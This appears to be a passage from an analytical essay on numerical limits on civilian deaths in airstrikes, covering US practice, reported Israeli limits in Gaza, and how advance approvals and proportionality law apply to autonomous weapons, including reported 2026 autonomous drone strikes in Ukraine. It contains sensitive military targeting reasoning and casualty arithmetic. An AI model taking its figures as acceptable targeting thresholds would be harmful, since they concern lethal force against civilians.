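Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer interviewed by Defense Daily, traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar with four people around him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said that nobody could prove it and stopped the strike. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set numerical limits on civilian harm in advance. By Gersten's account, the limits were meant to permit strikes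 as well as restrain them. If the limit was six and four civilians were present, the general could fire and the lawyers would have to stand down.

The limit was 30 civilian deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later limits depended on the target and the place. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) attributed the differences between places to politics. The limit was zero in Afghanistan because civilian deaths damaged relations with its government, but the Pentagon tolerated some deaths in Iraq and Syria. Politics can be a good reason to set a stricter limit than the law requires, but not a looser one.

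The value was zero for most targets during much of Barack Obama's presidency. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the limit was loosened in April 2016, whereas Defense Daily dates the change to the end of that year.

A strike above the cut-off value could still go ahead. A former official told BuzzFeed News (*This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*) that the number of expected deaths determined which level of commander had to approve it. Gersten recalls needing values of 14 or 15, and sometimes waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for them. He says that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. Perhaps the limit did little to restrain strikes, or perhaps officers asked only when they had a strong case. An autonomous weapon without a data link cannot contact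 a commander for approval, so its limit has to be absolute. If a commander gives such a weapon a cut-off value copied from a mission with human crews, a number that used to determine who had to approve a strike will instead prohibit every strike above it.

The Pentagon dropped the values in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that lower values had led to better outcomes for civilians, although the article gives no figures. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. When Iraqi forces put anti-aircraft missiles next to mosques, Deptula kept incidental harm very low by having his aircraft carry 500-pound bombs filled with concrete instead of explosive.

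Any limit also depends on how well analysts estimate the civilian harm a strike will cause. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, recalls using old census figures for Iraq, and he says the military has hardly ever compared its predictions with the actual deaths. In March 2017, American forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in west Mosul. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Even a strict limit would not have prevented these deaths unless someone had found the civilians first.

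### Limits reported in Gaza

The Israeli military reportedly changed its limits within hours of the Hamas attack. According to Ynetnews's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the military issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel. The order authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes on thousands of targets, including junior fighters whom the military had not prioritised in earlier conflicts.

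| Period | Reported limit on civilians put at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier conflicts with Hamas | None for most strikes, up to five for some, ten or more only rarely |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike |
| 8 October 2023 | Up to 500 a day across all strikes |
| Two days later | No daily limit |
| From November 2023 | Half the earlier number per strike for low-priority targets |

In some strikes on Hamas leaders, senior officers knowingly accepted a risk to more than 100 civilians.

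Other reports describe something similar to Zając's price tags, though applied by people rather than weapons. Firstpost, citing *Guardian* interviews, reports that the military had pre-authorised allowances of civilian deaths for specific types of target. Fortune (2024) cites the magazine *+972*, whose sources said that the military accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The same sources said that automated estimates of how many other people were in the building were often wrong. The *New York Times* found that officers frequently used mobile-phone activity across a wide area to estimate the risk to civilians, whereas in earlier operations they had tracked the particular building.

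The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirmed that it had changed its rules after 7 October, but said it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the law". It cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the use of civilians as human shields and the tunnels under Gaza. In its response to the *Guardian*, the IDF said that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precautions, and denied using AI to identify terrorists. According to The Washington Times (2024), the IDF also said that analysts must independently verify that each target complies with international law and the military's own restrictions.

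A senior officer told the *New York Times* that Israel believed its existence was under threat and had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly, which meant letting less senior officers approve them. That explains the speed and delegation better than the high limits on civilian deaths. Stopping fighters who were still killing people in Israel could justify a high limit, but it is harder to see how the same emergency justified accepting up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on any junior operative at home in Gaza. However, the reported figures are ceilings and do not show how many deaths officers expected from a typical strike.

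### When a limit becomes a quota

A limit becomes a quota when people treat the permitted harm as an allowance to use up. Michael Schmitt, who teaches law at West Point, thought mid-level officers might have understood the daily limit of 500 civilians put at risk as a quota. Israeli military sources told the *New York Times* that it was a precaution meant to limit the number of strikes. It would have allowed 25 strikes a day if each put 20 civilians at risk, or 500 if each put one at risk. An officer who saw in the evening that 300 of the 500 were left might have thought there was room for a doubtful strike. But the harm that other strikes had caused that day was irrelevant to whether this one was excessive. The published accounts do not establish how many officers, if any, misunderstood the limit in this way.

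A limit for each strike carries a similar risk if officers stop asking what the target is worth. Wright, who gave legal advice to American forces in Iraq, found that those forces relied almost exclusively on their own rules of engagement to assess proportionality. Trainers and superiors rarely encouraged legal advisers to apply the international rules first. Officers who work this way can easily come to believe that any strike within the limit is proportionate, even when the target is worth much less than was assumed when the limit was set.

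A weapon's programming can lead it to use most of the civilian deaths it is allowed, even when a much less harmful attack is almost as likely to succeed. Suppose the limit is 5 expected deaths and the weapon finds the launcher beside the village. It can strike at once, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and 4 expected deaths, or wait until the launcher drives into open country, with an 85 per cent chance of success and 0.1 expected deaths. If its engineers have programmed it to maximise the chance of success within the limit, it will strike at once. To prevent this, the commander could order it to choose the least harmful option with at least an 80 per cent chance of success, which would make it wait. The commander therefore has to decide how much of the chance of success to give up to protect the villagers, as well as how many deaths to allow.

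Whoever approves the limit must also decide how many expected civilian deaths to accept across all strikes. A limit of one expected death per launcher would allow up to 30 if the weapons find 30 launchers. A cap of 10 on the total would prevent that, but it could be misread as a quota, and weapons without a data link could not keep a shared count. A simpler solution is to send only 10 weapons with one warhead each.

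Investigators can look for signs of a quota in the records of past strikes. If the limit is 5 and most of the harm estimates lie between 4 and 5, someone may have been choosing strikes that used up the allowance, or adjusting the estimates to fall within the limit. The targets may also have been alike.

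## Keeping an advance approval valid after launch

A commander may set a sensible harm limit at nine o'clock and launch the weapon at ten, but the limit may be wrong by the time the weapon detects a launcher at noon. By then, a family may have moved back into the house beside the launcher, which raises the expected harm, or the flights that the launcher threatened may have finished, which lowers the military advantage. A strike that would have been proportionate at nine could be excessive after either change.

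A weapon with a good camera might detect the family, but its footage would not show that the flights have finished. It can therefore end up comparing a current estimate of harm with a limit that is three hours old.

According to Sari, the drafters of Additional Protocol I separated the duties of those who launch an attack from the duties of those who plan it, because the planners' observations might prove partly wrong and the situation might have changed. Under the British military manual, staff should review target lists constantly. For example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, staff must keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved list. These manuals' rules concern whether the target is lawful, but the estimate of civilian harm needs at least as much attention,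 because civilians usually move more often than headquarters do.

### When the attack begins

The ICRC considers that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessments. It also draws an analogy with Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby traps, under which several of the rules on attacks apply when somebody lays a mine, not when a vehicle later drives over it. On this view, the user must assess every possible strike in the area and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes while the weapon is active.

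Sari thinks activation is too early to assess proportionality. In his view, the rule applies to attacks directed at a specific military objective, and nobody can estimate the harm or the military advantage without knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. If people have left the choice of target to the weapon, the rule therefore applies only after activation, once the weapon has selected a target.

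Other lawyers regard the matter as unsettled. Sari cites a 2021 study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI in which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac treated three questions as open: how far ahead of a strike people may make the assessments, how long these remain valid after activation, and whether anyone must keep them current. They also wrote that an attack might begin at activation, at the identification of a potential target or at the selection of a target for force. Jonathan Kwik attributes much of the disagreement about the legality of autonomous weapons to different ideas of what counts as one attack.

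A commander who knows the most harm any strike could cause can judge all of them in advance, even though Sari is right that an estimate for an unknown target cannot describe the actual strike. If no strike in the sector would cause more than 0.1 expected deaths, and destroying even the least useful launcher would justify that, every possible strike is proportionate. The wording of Article 57 also supports the ICRC's position, because it requires planners to refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack, and the last human decision to launch comes at activation. Sari could reply that launching a weapon is not yet launching an attack.

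An investigator's questions would depend on when the proportionality rule applies. Suppose an officer activates the weapon at ten, displaced villagers return at eleven, and the weapon kills four of them at noon. If the attack began at ten, the investigator would ask whether the officer should have foreseen the villagers' return, and whether anyone could have called off the strike once they came back. If the rule applied only when the weapon chose its target, someone or something had to assess proportionality at that point, even if the forecast at ten was good.

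Daniele Amoroso takes a narrower position. As Sari quotes him, he accepts a proportionality calculation made at the planning stage only for weapons "without loitering capabilities" on deliberate targeting missions, which militaries plan against known targets. A missile programmed to hit a known bridge would qualify, and the weapon searching for launchers would not. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it is based on the type of mission, while the main difficulty is how much can change. A commander may be better able to predict the effects of a weapon that circles for ten minutes over empty sea than those of a missile that takes an hour to reach a bridge in a city.

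### An average over the sector

A commander who cannot assess the actual strike may be tempted to assess an average one. Suppose intelligence staff believe that 80 per cent of the launchers in the sector stand in open country, where a strike would cause 0.1 expected deaths, and that 20 per cent stand beside the village, where it would cause 4. If the weapon is equally likely to find any of them, the average is:

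- open country: 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08
- beside the village: 0.20 × 4 = 0.80
- total: 0.88 expected deaths per strike

The mission appears to comply with a limit of 1 only because 0.88 expected deaths is an average across the launchers in the sector. Four strikes in five would be far below the limit, and the fifth, beside the village, would be at four times the limit. If the commander sends five such weapons and each strikes the first launcher it finds, there is a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one strike takes place beside the village.

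The average also depends on how widely the staff draw the sector. If they include enough empty country that 95 per cent of the launchers are in the open, the average falls to 0.295, although a strike beside the village would kill just as many people as before. The enemy can also raise the average by placing more launchers beside the village. If the share there rises from 20 to 24 per cent, the average exceeds 1 and the approval no longer meets its own condition.

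Averaging is appropriate when nobody can know the outcome in advance. An artillery shell may land anywhere within a certain distance of its aimpoint, so the gunner has to weigh the possible results by their probability. But the weapon or a person could detect before the strike that a launcher stands beside a village, and hold fire. The ICRC requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the relevant figure is 4. This rules out the argument that, if an attack begins at activation, its expected harm is the 0.88 the commander expected then. Sari applies the rule to the target the weapon has actually chosen, which also gives 4. The ICRC and Sari disagree about timing, but neither allows the safe strikes to offset the dangerous one.

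The commander can therefore use the limit of 1 only if the weapon rechecks it for each launcher it finds, or if something else keeps the weapon away from the village.

### Asking a person again

Sari thinks the rule still binds attackers even though it applies late. Sari gives them three options once the weapon has found a target. They can have a person make the assessment, leave it to the machine, or program the weapon to disengage as soon as it identifies a risk of incidental harm.

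Returning the decision to a person deals with both kinds of stale information, because an officer at headquarters can know that the flights have finished and can look at the latest pictures of the village. The weapon has to send its sensor data, because the officer cannot check an estimate of 4 without it. Sari says that involving the officer will almost certainly slow the attack, and the weapon cannot reach the officer if the link is jammed.

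Even with a perfect link, officers can run out of time. Suppose one officer supervises ten weapons, each weapon finds two launchers an hour, and reviewing each case properly takes four minutes. The reviews would take 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 minutes every hour, so the officer would have to either let some launchers escape or approve some strikes without proper review.

An advance approval can reduce the officer's load. The commander might let the weapon strike without asking when the estimate is 0.5 or less, and require an answer for anything higher. With the same mix of launchers, only the 20 per cent beside the village would reach the officer, which is four cases and 16 minutes of work an hour. This works only if the machine recognises the difficult cases. If it misses the people in the houses and estimates 0.1, the officer will never see the case. The approval must also specify what the weapon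 does if nobody answers, and the only safe instruction is to hold fire.

### Leaving the assessment to the machine

A weapon that makes the whole assessment itself needs no answer from headquarters, but it still needs current facts. Sari doubts that present systems can make the value judgements involved. Even a machine that could make them would need to be told that the offensive had moved to another road, and it could not receive that update if it were cut off from headquarters, so better reasoning does not solve the problem of a changed plan.

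With a harm limit, the machine makes a new estimate of the harm for each launcher, but the limit is based on a launcher's value as assessed before the flight, which can become outdated. Headquarters can correct that value by radio if the link works. If the link may fail, the commander should set the limit for the lowest value that a launcher is likely to have before the approval expires.

### Breaking off when civilians appear

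A weapon that breaks off whenever it detects civilians does not need to judge how many deaths would be excessive. This is technically easier than a full assessment, but it still requires a reliable sensor. Suppose the sensor misses civilians one time in ten when they are present, and the weapon comes across a launcher beside an inhabited village four times. If the misses are independent, the chance that it detects the civilians every time is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, leaving a chance of about 34 per cent that it misses them at least once and carries out a strike with 4 expected deaths.

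The misses may well have a common cause. If the sensor cannot detect people indoors, it will probably fail in all four encounters during a rainstorm. In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that it misses the villagers all four times, and otherwise it never misses them. The average number of wrong strikes is 0.4 whether the misses are independent or correlated, but a correlated fault puts them all in one operation. If the misses were independent, a reviewer who wanted less than a 5 per cent chance of any wrong strike in four encounters would need a miss rate of about one in 80.

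Breaking off attacks still saves many lives compared with striking everything that matches the target profile. If the sensor prevents nine in ten of the strikes that would have killed someone, the sector's average falls from 0.88 to 0.088 expected deaths per launcher found.

The designer can make the rule safer by programming the weapon to strike only after confirming that the houses are empty. When its view is poor, the weapon will then hold fire, whereas one programmed to break off if it detects civilians would strike. But few sensors can confirm from the air that a house is empty, so the weapon would hardly ever strike near buildings.

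The main drawback of breaking off attacks to avoid civilian harm is that, according to Sari, it severely limits the usefulness of the weapons. An enemy who notices can make this worse by parking more launchers beside houses, even though using civilians as shields is unlawful. Sari adds that avoiding all harm to civilian objects will be harder than avoiding harm to people. Almost every field, wall and barn belongs to someone, and a weapon that broke off whenever it might damage a fence would be nearly useless. If the weapon is allowed to ignore such damage, a commander has to set another harm limit in advance, specifying what else it may ignore.

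### Limits on time, area and target

A commander can also limit how much can change by setting a time at which the approval expires. Suppose that each hour there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that would make the approval wrong. The chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, over a three-hour search and 46 per cent over twelve hours. A commander willing to accept a 10 per cent risk should therefore let the approval expire after two hours.

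Real sectors do not change at a steady rate. If the villagers are at home at noon and in distant fields by three, an approval that runs from two-thirty to four-thirty is safer than one that runs from noon to two. The approval period should also be counted from when the information was collected. If the only footage of the village dates from six in the morning, a weapon launched at ten with a three-hour expiry could strike based on information that is seven hours old.

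A weapon launched under an advance approval needs a set action for when that approval expires. The ICRC would require weapons that users cannot monitor and switch off to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve the military purpose of the launch. Weapons treaties contain precedents. A 1907 convention on naval contact mines required certain mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. To fall outside the definition of a banned cluster munition, a weapon must, among other things, contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

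Limits on the area can reduce expected deaths while leaving the weapon most of its sector. If the commander bars strikes within one kilometre of the village, the weapon loses about 3 of its 100 square kilometres. In the averaging example, that would cut expected deaths from 0.88 to 0.08, but the weapon could no longer attack a fifth of the launchers. The limit works only if the weapon can determine its position while the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, and only while the civilians stay where they are marked on the map. A column of refugees on a country road would be outside the protected circle. Reducing the total area and the number of strikes leaves the commander fewer such possibilities to consider.

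The ICRC also wants to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A requisitioned civilian lorry is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, so an approval to attack it can expire when the soldiers climb out. A weapon looking for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A weapon looking for a submarine's signature is much less likely to hit a merchant ship. The restriction makes the target more likely to still be lawful at the time of the strike, but it does not protect people nearby, because an object that is military by nature, such as the launcher, can still be beside a village.

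For that reason the ICRC would also confine the weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. If the zone is empty and the strike has no effects outside it, there is no incidental harm to weigh and the approval cannot become disproportionate. But it is hard to know that a zone is empty and to keep it empty. The ICRC notes that militaries sometimes use barriers, and the 1996 mines treaty requires fencing, monitoring and other measures to protect civilians from mines. Soldiers can fence off a strip along their own front line, but they can seldom fence off a sector behind the enemy's front line, where the launchers are. An evacuation order does not empty a village either, because some people are too old or ill to leave, and others come back for their animals.

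### Calling off a strike

The duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch, but it applies only if the problem becomes apparent, which cannot happen if the commander receives no information. The ICRC partly addresses this by requiring attackers to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It adds that instructions issued beforehand "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions".

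That sentence is a serious obstacle to any advance approval that gives people no role after launch. It does not rule out every weapon without a data link, because the duty covers only what is feasible, and the ICRC would accept self-neutralising weapons under strict limits. But attackers cannot claim that recall was infeasible if they chose a weapon that nobody can recall when they had a feasible alternative. The ICRC also holds that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the user's duty.

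One practical design would make the approval lapse unless people renew it. The weapon might need a short coded signal every ten minutes and stop attacking if the signal doesn't arrive. If a drone spotted refugees, headquarters would stop sending the signal. The signal takes much less bandwidth than video, but an enemy could protect every launcher in the sector by jamming it. A military that deploys autonomous weapons because it expects jamming will be reluctant to accept that. If it does without the signal, its commanders can't correct a mistake after launch, so they need an approval that expires soon and covers an area where little can change.

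### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how the division of work between people and machines can vary. The Harpy, which searches for radar emissions, leaves the machine relatively little to decide. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by Rafael, recognises targets from camera images, using features of each target type that it learned before the strike. According to Rafael, the operator normally selects the target type and assigns each weapon a particular target before release. Sari then assumes a more demanding mission, in which the weapon searches an area for air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

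| | Harpy | SPICE-250 on Sari's assumed search mission |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that it has found a target | A radar signal that matches its stored library | An image that resembles what it has learned |
| Choice among several targets | Not part of the configuration Sari describes | Ranks them and distributes the attack |
| Time between finding and striking | Dives once it has confirmed the signal | May have to track the target until it strikes |

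The Harpy rechecks part of the basis for the approval during the attack. A radar that is emitting is in use, so it probably still has military value, and the weapon aborts its dive if the signal stops. A camera provides no comparable evidence about a launcher, because one that its crew have abandoned looks much the same as one that is ready to fire.

The radar's signal gives no information about people nearby, so for them the approval depends entirely on what the commander knew beforehand. Kelsey Atherton, whom Sari cites, reports that the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, while the American HARM missile must find its target during a short flight. If the chance of a change that invalidates the approval is 5 per cent per hour, the risk is about 12 per cent over two and a half hours and below 0.2 per cent over a two-minute missile flight.

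In its standard use, the SPICE-250 comes closer to meeting Amoroso's condition, because somebody has assessed a particular target before release. But Rafael says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the weapon may attack something else if it cannot find that target, and has mentioned automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. If the assigned launcher has left open country and the weapon switches to the launcher beside the village, the commander's estimate of 0.1 deaths no longer applies to the strike. The approval should therefore state what the weapon must do if it cannot find its assigned target.

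Sari also warns that a weapon that adjusted its own target profiles or required level of certainty would blur the line between applying a person's legal classification and making a new one. Similarly, a commander who approved a weapon that needs 95 per cent confidence before striking has not approved one that later lowers its own threshold to 80 per cent. Locking these settings before launch would prevent this, but the weapon could not then adapt to a new camouflage pattern.

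### Autonomous drone attacks in Ukraine

Two attacks that became public in 2026 suggest how such approvals work in practice. In the earlier one, the test near Bakhmut, ten drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates New Scientist's report of the test to 10 June. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the contested town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

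The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave this account to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware, people piloted other drones over the area afterwards, and the Ukrainians concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is weak evidence for assessing the approval. A later flight can find a body, but it cannot show whether the soldier was already wounded or trying to surrender when the drone arrived, and the law protects soldiers in both situations. The reports also don't say who was in the truck. Whoever launched the drones needed good grounds to believe that everything the drones could hit in that area would remain a lawful target until the last one had struck.

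The other attack killed three civilians, aged 19, 41 and 48, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukraine attributed it to an experimental Russian drone guided by AI. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays that operators had directed the drone beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that they had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and that it flew without any link to its operators. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the drone's Nvidia computer is a model not sold in Russia but available through resale markets.

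CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks, scattering fragments. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). All these reports draw on the same newspaper investigation, which relied on officials and experts from one side of the war, so they do not independently confirm each other.

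Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and uses the case to show that it is hard to hold anyone responsible under existing law. But if the operators chose that particular petrol station, people could have assessed it and its surroundings before launch. They would first have had to decide whether it was a lawful target. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and becomes a military objective only if it contributes to military action, for example by fuelling army vehicles. An approval to attack one can therefore lapse when its use changes.

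Even an accurate estimate of the harm from striking the tanks could also have left out the people who died, because they were near the wall that the drone hit on the way. An approval for such a drone has to cover the route as well as the target. If a drone has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a building during its flight, and such a crash would kill three people, the flight adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 expected deaths. This is more than the 0.1 expected from striking the launcher in open country.
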